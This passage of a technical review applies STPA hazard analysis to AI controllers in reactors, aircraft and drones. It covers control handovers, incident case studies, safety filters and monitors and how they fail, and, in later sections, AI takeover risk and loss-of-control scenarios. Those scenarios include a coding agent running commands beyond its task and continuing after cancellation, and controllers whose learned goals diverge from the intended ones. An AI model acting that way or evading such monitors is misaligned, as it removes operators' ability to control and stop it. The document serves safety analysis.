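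- **In the human.** The operator may trust the automation too much or too little, lack the training or experience to interpret a trigger, or be distracted, tired or otherwise unable to respond.
- **In the interface.** The dashboard may present the triggers, the process or the automation's status badly. Something may block the operator's view of it, or someone may have switched it off.

This is close to the bare list of factors that the handbook warns against, because it doesn't connect the causes to particular UCAs or to each other. The worst cases probably combine causes from all three groups. Suppose the training data did not include a slow leak, so the AI compensates for one instead of reporting it. The display shows only that the water level is normal, which is true. The operator has seen the AI hold the level for months, so they don't look further. When the leak becomes too large to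 compensate for, the AI asks the operator to take over, an hour after the leak began.

Trust is the hardest of these causes to remove, because good performance increases it. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that when a system is highly accurate, people check it less and become less likely to notice when it fails. A more reliable AI reduces the number of takeovers but may make each remaining one more dangerous. Bye asks whether analysts can still assume that people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring. He also asks about a new generation of operators who will only ever have monitored.

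Mascherona and colleagues propose handover mechanisms with redundancy, fail-safes and a structured protocol, as well as better operator training, interfaces and decision support. They also propose "AI trust calibration", by which they mean making the AI transparent enough that operators do not rely on it too much. They recommend several independent layers of defence because an analysis may miss some causes. These proposals are sensible, but almost none are specific enough to test. A requirement such as "the AI must keep control until the operator has confirmed the takeover, unless the AI has detected a fault in itself" would be easier to implement and to criticise.

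Transparency may not have the intended effect either. Bye distinguishes explaining the automation's inner workings from explaining its function and the reasons for its conclusions. He expects the second kind of transparency to be more achievable with AI, and it is probably the kind that helps during reorientation. An operator with 17 seconds needs to know that the letdown valve is fully open and pressure is still rising, not how the network weighted its inputs.

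### Which AI the paper assumes

The analysis covers narrow AI, which is built for one constrained task. Mascherona and colleagues take six limitations of such systems from a 2023 book. The systems cannot transfer knowledge between fields, depend on the quality of their training data, and lack common sense. They also cannot adapt to new situations without reprogramming or retraining, make decisions that are hard to interpret, and need a lot of computing power and expertise. The researchers ask whether control can pass safely between the AI and an operator, and assume that AI is suitable for such work.

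Some of these limitations still apply to the learned controllers that researchers connect to reactors. Chatzidakis (2026) describes a semi-autonomous design for PUR-1. One learned model identifies the reactor's state, such as startup or constant power, and others reconstruct the sensor readings to detect anomalies. Written rules then limit which control actions the system may consider. Another model predicts the result of each permitted action, and a scoring system picks the best one that would not violate a safety constraint.

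Dependence on data remains a problem in this design. Chatzidakis notes that the amount of abnormal data available can limit how well a model detects cyberattacks. Interpretation is less of an obstacle than the 2025 list suggests, at least for tracing an anomaly to a falsified sensor signal, which an existing technique can do. The exclusion rule also provides a fallback trigger, since the system should hand control to the operator if every permitted action would exceed a constraint. The slides do not explain what happens then. The operator may have no good action left by that time either, so an earlier trigger, such as a shrinking number of acceptable actions, would be better.

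The list no longer describes AI in general. By late 2026, general-purpose models work across fields and adapt to new instructions without retraining. If a plant used one, two of the paper's assumptions would fail, which would not necessarily make the plant safer. Engineers can write down and monitor the range in which a narrow controller is meant to work, but a general model might keep giving plausible commands in untested conditions, with no obvious point at which to request a takeover. Bye prefers confinement, which means restricting a learned controller to a limited set of inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its intended use.

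The UCA table hardly depends on these assumptions. Bye doubts that AI-based automation will introduce human failure modes that other automation doesn't, because such failures depend on the human's role rather than on how the technology works. Most cells in the table would also apply to a conventional autopilot. Changing the AI mainly affects the causes of the unsafe control actions, as it did with the steam valve and the Stirling engine.

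In 2025 Mascherona and colleagues wrote that control of a hazardous nuclear process by machine alone, or shared between human and machine, was "yet to be seen" in its more advanced forms. That statement is now out of date, because the PUR-1 test that Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026 put a learned model into the control loop of a real reactor. The fallback in that test was the reactor's own safety system, which is separate from both the AI and the operator and is not covered by the seven actions.

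### Two meanings of "takeover"

Mascherona and colleagues cite Baum (2024), *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, for the claim that the transfer of control is highly risky, but the article does not support it. Baum discusses AI systems that take control of the world, leaving humans unable to shut them down or determine their own fate. He does not discuss operators, control rooms or the handover of a process. Mascherona and colleagues seem to have confused two meanings of "takeover".

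Baum lists six capabilities that an AI might need for such a takeover: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. He combines them in a deliberately simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P_K is the probability of a catastrophic takeover if it is able. None of these terms would help an engineer estimate whether an operator can regain control of a pressuriser in 40 seconds. Baum also concluded that the language models of 2024 fell well short of the capabilities needed for takeover, above all in planning. Those models are now two years old, and planning has improved a great deal since.

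In a control room, a takeover is a normal part of operation. Designers intend for the AI or the operator to be able to take over a single process from the other, and the danger is that they do so badly or not at all. Baum uses "takeover" to mean an event that is itself a disaster. The two meanings are easy to confuse because researchers now use STPA to study both. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, applies the same four steps to the risk that people lose control of AI.

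Mascherona and colleagues' argument holds despite the mistake. Their Arkansas example directly supports it, and so does another source they cite, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about the work automation leaves to people.

The two meanings come close in one of Baum's scenarios, where no AI has to seize control because people hand over more and more of the economy and its infrastructure until they cannot remove the automation without severe failures. At a single plant, this would resemble the last cell of action 7, in which the AI keeps control after the operator has asked for it, except that the operators would have stopped asking because they could no longer run the process themselves. A plant can check whether its operators still can by having them take over at regular intervals, when nothing is wrong and there is plenty of time.

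## Takeovers that went wrong in control rooms and cars

The seven takeover actions in the previous section came from general definitions. The 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, which Mascherona and colleagues cite, is a real case to check them against. No AI was involved there or at the Callaway plant in 2003, but in both cases a crew misjudged what the reactor or its automation was doing.

### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2010

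On the evening of 25 April 2010, Unit 1 had just restarted after refuelling and was holding at about 19.5% power. That figure came from a heat balance, a calculation based on the heat leaving the reactor. The neutron detectors outside the core read about 30% because staff had set them high for tests at low power. The plant's rules required technicians to recalibrate the detectors whenever the two figures differed by more than 4%.

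The detectors also feed the integrated control system (ICS), which moves the control rods automatically, so adjusting a detector can move the rods. The calibration procedure therefore begins with an operator switching two control stations to manual, one for reactor demand and one for the rods. Entergy's *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010), the plant owner's report to the NRC, records that nobody read out that step. Instead, the technician said, "we are ready to place the ICS to manual," and the operator replied, "ICS is in manual." The technician signed off the step, but only the reactor demand station was in manual; the rod station was still in automatic.

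The technicians adjusted the first of four detector channels without trouble. When they switched the second to its test setting, the control system registered a large error in reactor power and withdrew rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose from 30% to 49.55%. One protection channel tripped on high power and another on high coolant pressure, which was enough to trip the reactor. All the rods went in. Entergy judged the risk insignificant.

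True power probably stayed well below 49.55%. If the detectors were overreading by the same proportion throughout, it reached about 32% (49.55 × 19.5 / 30). Lower true power would also explain why the channel the technicians had already corrected tripped on pressure rather than power. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010) gives the high-power limit as 50%, which the uncorrected channel reached early because it was reading high. The second channel was in bypass for the calibration, which left three channels to protect the reactor.

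Four controllers took part, and three of them had a wrong process model:

| Controller | Process model | Actual state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | The rods are in manual | The rods are in automatic | Switches a detector channel to test |
| Operator | The control system is in manual | Only the reactor demand station is | Does not switch the rod station |
| Control system | Power is far from its target | Power is steady | Withdraws the rods |
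| Protection system | Power and pressure are too high | Pressure is high, and the power reading is probably exaggerated | Trips the reactor |

The main UCA is "the operator does not switch the rod station to manual when technicians are about to disturb the power signal that the rod control uses". It fits the takeover table's category for an operator who does not complete a takeover, so the categories pass this part of the test.

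They cover the context less well. None of the example fallback triggers from Mascherona and colleagues was present when the technician and the operator spoke. The reason for switching to manual was planned work on a sensor, which the list of triggers should include. The seven actions also leave out the technician, who asked for the transfer and then changed the feedback to the machine. Someone will also have to recalibrate the sensors in a plant with an AI controller, and an AI that treats a test signal as real could respond the same way.

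The Arkansas event also shows that, in a design with several automatic functions, the question of who is in charge needs a separate answer for each function. At Arkansas, the answer differed between two stations that everybody called by the same name. The display and the spoken procedure should both name the function.

Once the rods began to move, the operators had no realistic chance of recovery. Beaulieu (2010), in *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*, circulated a draft of the notice that the NRC sent to all plants the following January. According to the draft, events moved too fast for the operators to finish diagnosing the withdrawal and act. They were licensed operators in a staffed control room, and they had about as much time as the invented 40-second budget in the previous section.

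### Procedures as a remedy

Entergy blames the trip mainly on people not following the procedure. The technician should have read the step word for word, and the operator should have checked the stations and had a colleague confirm. Beaulieu adds that there was no briefing before the job and too little supervision. The calibration was normally done twice a week, and this routine may have made loose wording feel safe.

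The remedies were meetings, extra oversight in the control room, interim guidance and training. When inspectors returned, they found that the plant's own investigation had chosen a procedure change to prevent a recurrence. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2011) concludes that the investigation and its corrective actions did not fully address the violation, and that the investigation left out some organisational weaknesses. Entergy agreed to revise it.

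Rewriting the procedure is an odd main remedy when people did not follow the original. An STPA analyst would start from the missing feedback. The technician could learn the state of the rod station only by asking. An interlock could prevent the test switch from working until the rod station is in manual, or the control system could hold the rods still when one detector channel suddenly departs from the other three. Either would work regardless of what the two people said to each other. Both would need their own analysis, since holding the rods still at the wrong moment is also dangerous.

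Transfers also happen by accident. The NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals* lists a case from March 2019 in which operators trying to lower reactive power mistakenly switched the voltage regulator from automatic to manual. In the takeover table, this is an operator taking over with no trigger present.

### Callaway, 2003

Callaway, a pressurised water reactor in Missouri, had to shut down on 21 October 2003 unless electricians could repair a failed inverter that supplied power to safety equipment. Operators reduced power through the night, then paused to give the electricians more time. The most detailed timeline is in *Callaway Plant Passive Reactor Shutdown*, a 2013 paper by Criscione, a former senior reactor operator at the plant who later became a risk engineer at the NRC. Drey (2013), a board member of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, sent the paper to the NRC's chairman.

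| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:36 | Operators stop reducing power, at about 9% |
| 10:00 | The coolant has cooled by about 5 °C and falls below the minimum temperature for running the reactor |
| 10:13 | Operators trip the turbine to warm the coolant |
| 10:18 | The chain reaction is dying away |
| 10:39 | Power reaches the source range, about a millionth of the design maximum |
| 11:25 | A detector for the source range switches on and sets off an alarm |
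| 12:05 | Operators begin to insert the control rods |

Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, caused much of this. While the operators were still reducing power, other effects outweighed the xenon, so the operators had to keep adding boron or inserting rods to hold the reaction back. After they stopped, the xenon kept building up and the reactor cooled. Tripping the turbine then cut the flow of steam, which warmed the coolant within minutes, and the warmer coolant weakened the reaction further. Nobody had ordered the reactor to shut down, but its power fell by a factor of 100,000 in 20 minutes, according to the NRC's *Callaway Plant* (2007).

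Criscione reports that the crew attributed the falling temperature to some turbine drain valves they had recently opened, and spent their time troubleshooting those valves. He considers this explanation wrong. Beaulieu's draft blames both the drains and the xenon. In both accounts, the crew's process model lacked the most important variable, and they focused on equipment that could not solve the problem.

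The operators testified under oath that they knew the reactor had shut down but had more urgent things to do than insert the rods, and the utility took the same position. Criscione argues that they did not notice the shutdown for 67 minutes, until the alarm at 11:25, and cites a 2011 letter in which the NRC came to the same view. He also alleges that the crew waited another 40 minutes to hide the event from management. The utility says they were aligning equipment and holding briefings.

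The danger was small, and Criscione himself puts the risk of core damage well below that of normal full-power operation. But the rods were still out, and only the xenon, which would eventually decay, kept the reactor from restarting. The NRC's draft notice mentions another plant where a reactor restarted unintentionally because the crew delayed inserting the remaining rods.

### Does it matter what the operators thought?

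By December 2010 Criscione was working for the NRC, and he formally refused to agree to its notice about the event. His objection, in *Non-Concurrence Process*, rested on two yes-or-no questions. Did the shift manager know that tripping the turbine would shut down the reactor? Did any operators know that it had shut down before the alarm at 11:25? He argued that the NRC should not publish lessons from an event without knowing the answers.

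The NRC declined to answer in the notice. It replied that other plants needed to know what the operators did, "not what operators thought", and that more detail would not lead anyone to act differently. It also described any contribution from the control room's instruments as speculative.

STPA supports both positions, but at different steps. The unsafe control action was that the crew did not insert the rods when the reactor had shut down and only xenon was keeping it shut down. This is the same whatever the crew believed, so the NRC's approach is enough to identify it. Developing the loss scenarios requires asking Criscione's questions, because the remedies depend on the answers.

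| | If the operators did not know | If the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | False process model | Poor choice of priorities |
| Evidence to look for | Instruments that mislead at very low power | Tasks that competed for the crew's time |
| Criscione's suggestions | Hold power near 10%, where the reactor is easier to control, and begin inserting rods earlier | Trip the reactor if the crew is too busy to control it, and formally calculate the margin against a restart |

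Criscione was referring to the main power and temperature readings and to another set of detectors, which the designers had laid out for startups. At very low power, the main readings no longer show how much fission is going on, because leftover radioactivity in the fuel still produces heat and radiation. All of these instruments could work to specification and still leave the crew with a false picture of the reactor, much like the level indicator at Three Mile Island.

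The NRC's best argument is that inserting the rods promptly is the right lesson in either case. That is enough for a notice to existing plants, but designers of a new control room, or of an AI that runs one, would want more. They can treat both columns of the table as possible and design for both without settling what the Callaway crew knew.

At normal power, a pressurised water reactor partly regulates itself, because a drop in power cools the fuel and water, which strengthens the reaction again. Criscione explains that below a certain power this effect fades and operators have to control the reaction directly. The crew at Callaway therefore had to take over this task, and no alarm alerted them to the change. The event does not fit any of the seven actions, because no machine handed control to a human. A takeover analysis should still include such changes, since an AI tuned for normal power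 could also lose the reactor's self-regulation without receiving any signal.

Inspectors found in 2007 that the plant had waited more than three years after the event to improve its training. In June 2005 the plant had a similar shutdown. Criscione thinks earlier changes to the procedures would probably have prevented it.

### Drivers who have to take over

Control rooms produce few takeover failures to study, but researchers can measure drivers in a simulator. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), from the US Department of Transportation, used STPA and older methods to analyze systems that steer a car to keep it in its lane. It treated an improper transition of control between driver and system as a separate hazard, as Mascherona and colleagues later did for reactors.

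In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the driver does something else, then sounds a request to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Because of this practice effect, the average may be too low for real driving, where a driver may go months without a takeover.

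Most of these experiments forced a quick response, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers resume control when they felt ready. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds, or six when reading, but individual times ranged from about two seconds to more than 25. A time budget for drivers would have to allow for that range.

Speed is also a poor measure of how well a takeover goes. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse. They took control before they had a good understanding of the road, braking more and checking the surrounding traffic less.

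In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the takeover request came far too late for any driver to respond. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. When it recognised the danger, a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent false alarms, held back its response. The warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

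Both halves of the control loop, the driver and the automation, contributed to the failure. The designers relied on a human to take over, gave that human nothing to do for long stretches, and built a delay into the machine's side of the handover. In STPA terms, the software had a false process model, and its takeover request was a UCA because it came too late.

These takeover times do not apply to reactors, where operators hold licences, practise on simulators and work in crews, and many processes take minutes or hours. But an operator has to work out the reactor's state from instruments, while a driver who looks up can see the road. At Arkansas, a trained crew still had no diagnosis after 38 seconds, longer than the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took to resume control. Reactor operators should still vary widely in how fast they respond, and they may have control before they understand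 the situation.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was about conventional process control. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they regard people as unreliable. This leaves the operator to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watch the machine, and step in when it fails.

She argues that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the process, because people build it up by acting and seeing the result. People also cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. If the designers chose a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. A controller can also hide a developing fault by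 compensating for it, as in the earlier example of the slow leak. The operator then takes over an abnormal process with weakened skills and no recent feel for its behaviour. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

Lack of practice explains Callaway better than Arkansas. The calibration at Arkansas was a twice-weekly job, so lack of practice can hardly explain what happened there. At Callaway the crew was holding the reactor at very low power, which plants seldom do. The training just before the shutdown left out the difficult part. According to Beaulieu's draft, it did not cover operation below 10% power or anything after the turbine trip.

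Bainbridge proposed restoring operators' practice through a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular simulator training where that is impossible. Nuclear operators already train on simulators, but she recognized that simulator training can't cover faults nobody has imagined. General strategies for diagnosis may help more than rehearsed responses.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and broadly confirmed Bainbridge. More automation improved routine performance but made people cope worse when it failed, especially once the machine chose actions instead of just presenting information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find this pattern when they tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator.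 Expertise and a realistic control room may protect people from an effect that is strong in laboratory tasks. But those operators had learned their trade on plants that still relied on operators, so the result does not answer Bye's question about a generation that has only monitored automated systems.

The most practical response is to stop relying on people when action is urgent. At Arkansas, the protection system tripped the reactor within about a minute, so it did not matter that the operators were still working out what had happened. This approach works only for dangers that an automatic limit covers. At Callaway, the source-range detectors, which have their own automatic protections, stayed off for 45 minutes after the reactor entered the range they were built for.

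## When the controller has learned its behaviour

Investigators at Arkansas and Callaway could interview the crews and read their procedures. When the controller is a neural network, there are no written rules to read, and investigators cannot ask it what state it inferred the reactor was in.

A control structure diagram does not show this difference. Thomas (2024) draws the autonomous controller of an uncrewed aircraft with the same two boxes as the remote operator above it, one for decision making and one for the process model. But a network's decision making consists of numerical weights, often many thousands, adjusted during training. An engineer can print the weights but cannot review them as rules. The process model is even harder to find. A conventional train door controller has a variable that records whether the train is moving, whereas in a network any equivalent may be spread over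 many internal values that also have other functions.

Most of STPA does not depend on the controller's process model or control algorithm, since the hazards and context tables are the same for any controller. Loss scenarios are harder to work out when the controller is a neural network. If the network opens a valve at the wrong moment, engineers can see its input readings and its command, but they cannot easily tell whether it misjudged the state of the plant or judged it correctly and responded badly. The difference affects the remedy, because better sensors might fix a misjudgment, while a bad response needs different training.

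Some adaptive software avoids the problem by design. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) studies programs that reconfigure themselves while running. In the architecture it uses, a shared store holds explicit models of the system, its surroundings and its goals. The paper treats this store as the process model, and an analyst can compare its contents with the facts.

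Diemert and Weber also classify adaptations by when engineers can show that they are safe. The easiest to defend are choices from a fixed list of settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions. At the other extreme, there is no such list, and the system has to assess each change while it is running. A controller that keeps learning in operation would probably belong at this extreme, which is a good reason to freeze a reactor controller's weights before testing it.

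Researchers are also trying to analyse the internal workings of networks directly. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) treats a trained network as a control system whose state is the set of all its internal values. Near a given operating point, the method calculates how easily the inputs excite each internal unit and how strongly that unit affects the output. This could show which units matter for a valve command at a particular pressure, but the results may differ at another pressure. It would not show what a unit represents, such as "the letdown pipe is clear". The paper does not present the method as a complete theory.

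### Testing a drone one task at a time

An analyst who cannot read a controller can still test how it behaves. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of STPA built around such tests, for controllers that learn by reinforcement learning (RL). A slide in the earlier *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, 2025) is titled "System-Theoretic Process Analysis is not Sufficient for RL".

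Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. A single network learned the whole flight and turns sensor readings directly into actions, so there is no separate "avoid the tree" command to put in a control structure. They therefore divide the mission into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They train the network on the whole mission, because some useful behaviour may emerge only that way, but test each subtask separately.

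The RL-STPA paper lists four UCAs for obstacle avoidance: the network fails to avoid an obstacle, dodges one that isn't there, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. These would fit almost any drone. In Thomas's method, the analyst would now work out the exact conditions that make each command unsafe, whereas in RL-STPA those conditions come mainly from experiments.

The experiments are perturbation tests, in which the drone repeats a subtask while the testers vary the conditions. The framework covers sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings, slow or noisy actuators, wind, fog and moving obstacles. The published results cover wind and the number of trees, with 20 runs for each case.

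| Wind | Successful obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The success rate fell to 90% with three trees instead of one, even without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues examined the flight paths and attributed the failures mainly to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. In wind, some manoeuvres were too weak and others too strong.

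The calm test with one tree is the best argument for the method. The drone succeeded in all 20 runs, so counting successes alone would have revealed no problem. But the analysis had started from hazards, one of which was passing within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, and the flight paths showed the drone passing that close.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is safe to deploy around obstacles of constant size in winds up to 4.5 m/s. Their results do not support this. They define passing too close to an obstacle as a hazard even without a collision, and the drone did this in still air. At 4.5 m/s, one run in 20 failed. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, so a test of this size can reveal a large weakness but cannot rule one out.

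The hazards then guide further training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a training stage of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether the retrained drone flew better. Retraining can change behaviour that was satisfactory. For example, a drone that copes better with wind might land worse, so the procedure returns to the subtasks after each round.

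The tests also do not fully establish why success falls as wind rises. The cause could be that the network was never trained in wind, or that its sensors do not let it estimate wind speed. Senczyszyn and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to the lack of training. If the sensors are the cause, adding another will help more than further training.

Testing every combination of the eight disturbances at five levels each would take 390,625 cases, because the number multiplies as it does in a context table. The researchers suggest concentrating future tests on the riskiest regions. They did not run a standard evaluation alongside their own, and a competent tester might well have tried wind without STPA. The hazard list still gave them a reason to measure distance as well as success. A nuclear team with a plant simulator could run similar tests, for example by starting a pressure controller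 like KAERI's outside the band in which it was trained.

### Putting a monitor over the network

Engineers can also limit what the network's commands can do without interpreting the network itself. In run-time assurance, a separate program monitors the system's state and changes or replaces any command that would break a safety limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe their analysis in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* as the first STPA of a neural network under such a monitor.

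They analysed a proposed flight test in which a network would fly a jet into formation with a crewed aircraft. The monitor would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside the test area. A separate envelope monitor would check quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

The monitor is a filter. At each moment it selects the command *u* that is closest to the network's desired command while meeting every safety condition:

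minimise |*u*_desired − *u*|², subject to the safety conditions

The conditions have to account for future states, because a jet that is at the minimum distance but closing fast has not yet broken the limit, though it may be too late to avoid doing so. The filter therefore restricts how quickly a safety margin can shrink, and the restriction tightens as the margin gets smaller.

The same idea would work for pressure in a reactor vessel. If *m* is the gap between the pressure and the vessel's limit, a simple condition is:

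d*m*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *m*

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.1 per minute. The pressure may then rise by at most 1 kg/cm² per minute when the margin is 10 kg/cm², and by at most 0.2 kg/cm² per minute when the margin is 2 kg/cm². The filter would let the network's valve commands through unless they would break this limit. It works only if the valves are powerful enough to slow the pressure rise in time.

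Hobbs and colleagues still list the network's own UCAs. It might command a collision course, send no command because of a fault, or send one that is not synchronised with the rest of the aircraft. The filter guards against the collision course, but it does not account for the lead aircraft's turbulent wake or the safety pilot's need to keep that aircraft in sight. The researchers propose training the network with penalties for breaking these "soft" constraints and leave the remaining risk to the pilot.

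The filter sends commands too, so it is a controller with UCAs of its own:

| How the filter's command is unsafe | Possible cause | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given, but breaks the safe distance | The position report is wrong | Check readings against their history and the aircraft's limits |
| Given, but with the wrong speed | The filter sends feet per second and the next unit expects knots | Use the same units |
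| Given, but outside the envelope monitor's limits | The jet is in a state the filter was not designed for | Design the filter to stay within those limits |
| Given too late | The calculation takes too long | Finish within a fixed part of each cycle |
| Not given | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |

In another scenario, the crew switches the filter off, then on again when the jet is already too close to the other aircraft. Even if the filter can keep the jet at a safe distance, it may not be able to restore that distance once it is lost, so Hobbs and colleagues want the display to warn the crew first.

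They want the filter to be completely independent of the network, but the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all use the same position reports, so a false report could mislead all three. They propose that the pilot check by looking out of the window. Sharing data is a more serious weakness in a reactor, because operators cannot see its pressure directly. A monitor there would need its own sensors, preferably of a different type.

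The analysis keeps growing, because the envelope monitor, the pilot, and the switch that selects between the filter and the pilot also need UCA tables. The effort is still worthwhile because the filter has written rules and a process model made of a few named variables, which STPA handles well. But the filter can protect only against hazards that engineers can express as limits on measured quantities.

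### Monitors in practice

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports later flight tests of a filter of this general kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues had considered for their own test. The filter blends the pilot's command with a prepared recovery manoeuvre and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the jet approaches a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the jet within limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

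These flights show that the filter works on a full-size aircraft, but it was supervising a human rather than a network. The Air Force Research Laboratory, where Hobbs works, is still working on learned control. One current project concerns spacecraft, and *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) covers testing them in stages.

A monitor can also disturb the controller it supervises. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a drone controller that keeps learning in flight by correcting the difference between the expected and actual response. When a safety filter changes a command, the drone's response differs from the expected one. Unless the designers account for the filter's intervention, the learning component treats this difference as an error and increases its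 corrections, which can reach their maximum and may make the drone less stable. In STPA terms, the learning component has a false process model because it lacks feedback about which command the drone received. An analyst who studied the learning component and the filter separately could easily miss this problem.

Overriding commands may also be the wrong remedy. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones on crowded routes. A network had learned to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart by adjusting their speeds, but it had trained only with accurate satellite positions. Zongo and Wei added position errors of up to 60 metres in each direction and compared two safeguards, which both used the same estimate of the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings.

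One safeguard checked the network's commands against that estimate and overrode the unsafe ones, but this hardly reduced the number of near-collisions. The other gave the network the estimate in place of the original readings and left the response to the network. This cut near-collisions by 90%.

The result fits an STPA explanation in which bad feedback, rather than a bad control algorithm, caused the unsafe commands. Overrides may still be useful, because the one in this study looked only one second ahead and could choose only between slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. Correcting the readings alone leaves the network's command unchecked, but a reactor could have both safeguards.

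### General-purpose AI in the control loop

The controllers described so far have one job and a small set of commands, whereas general-purpose AI systems can write software, run programs and carry out long tasks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) counts AI agents among the possible controllers in an STPA diagram. Two later studies use STPA to analyse loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

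*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple control structure in which a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. The human can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards or shut it down. The central UCA is failing to give the shutdown command, or giving it too late, after the AI has broken a safety constraint. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially difficult because an AI can act faster than a person can respond.

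Many causes of unsafe control actions lie with people and organisations. Rules may lag behind the technology, or a company may depend on an AI so heavily that nobody is willing to stop it. Managers may relax a safeguard after a period without incidents, even though the lack of incidents may have been luck. The human's process model can also be wrong about what the AI can do, so the human may set safeguards that are too weak for an AI they underestimate, or give an AI they overestimate a job it cannot do.

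*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* places the AI in the middle of the hierarchy. A company's safety and security oversight team is at the top, followed by a software engineer, an AI coding agent and the company's code. The agent is a controlled process for the people above it and a controller for the code below. This structure was reconstructed from public documents, so it does not describe any particular company. The table gives some of the main UCAs.

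| Controller | Command | How it is unsafe | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight team | Stop the agent | Given too late | The agent has already produced harmful output |
| Engineer | Change permissions | Not given | The agent has more access than its task requires |
| Engineer | Correct the agent | Not given | The agent is not doing the task as specified |
| AI agent | Write code | Given too late | The engineer has cancelled the task |
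| AI agent | Run system commands | Given | The commands go beyond the task |

The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into roughly 30 types. Most types do not depend on the AI having goals. For example, a decision procedure takes too long, two teams each assume the other is responsible, or reviewers stop checking because the agent's earlier work was good. Tests of the AI model alone would miss these causes, which is the paper's main argument for using STPA.

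Some of the links to hazards are weak. The paper's table lists stopping a normally working agent as unsafe and links it to two hazards, safeguards that do not match the agent's abilities and a task beyond its tested range, but stopping the agent causes neither. A needless reactor trip was a UCA because its hazard list included shutdown, whereas the hazard list for the agent does not include needless interruption.

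The commands are also much broader than those in a plant. "Close the valve" describes one physical action, whereas "run system commands" covers almost anything a computer can do, so one row of the table stands for an enormous number of actions. An analyst can fill in every cell and still have examined very few of those actions.

### Controllers with ends of their own

STPA attributes many unsafe commands to false beliefs and bad feedback. The drone that flew too close to a tree in still air does not fit this explanation well. Its sensor measured the distance to the tree, and Senczyszyn and colleagues responded by changing the reward rather than the sensor. The network had probably learned to reach its target without giving enough weight to that distance, so its learned goal differed slightly from the one its designers intended.

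STPA can place this cause in the control algorithm. Analysts have also applied STPA to people, who have their own goals. The operator who delays closing the steam valve to avoid the cost of a shutdown, for example, may do so even when reading the plant correctly. Barrett and colleagues make a similar comparison with a chief executive who controls an organisation far more capable than any one person. They accept that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive.

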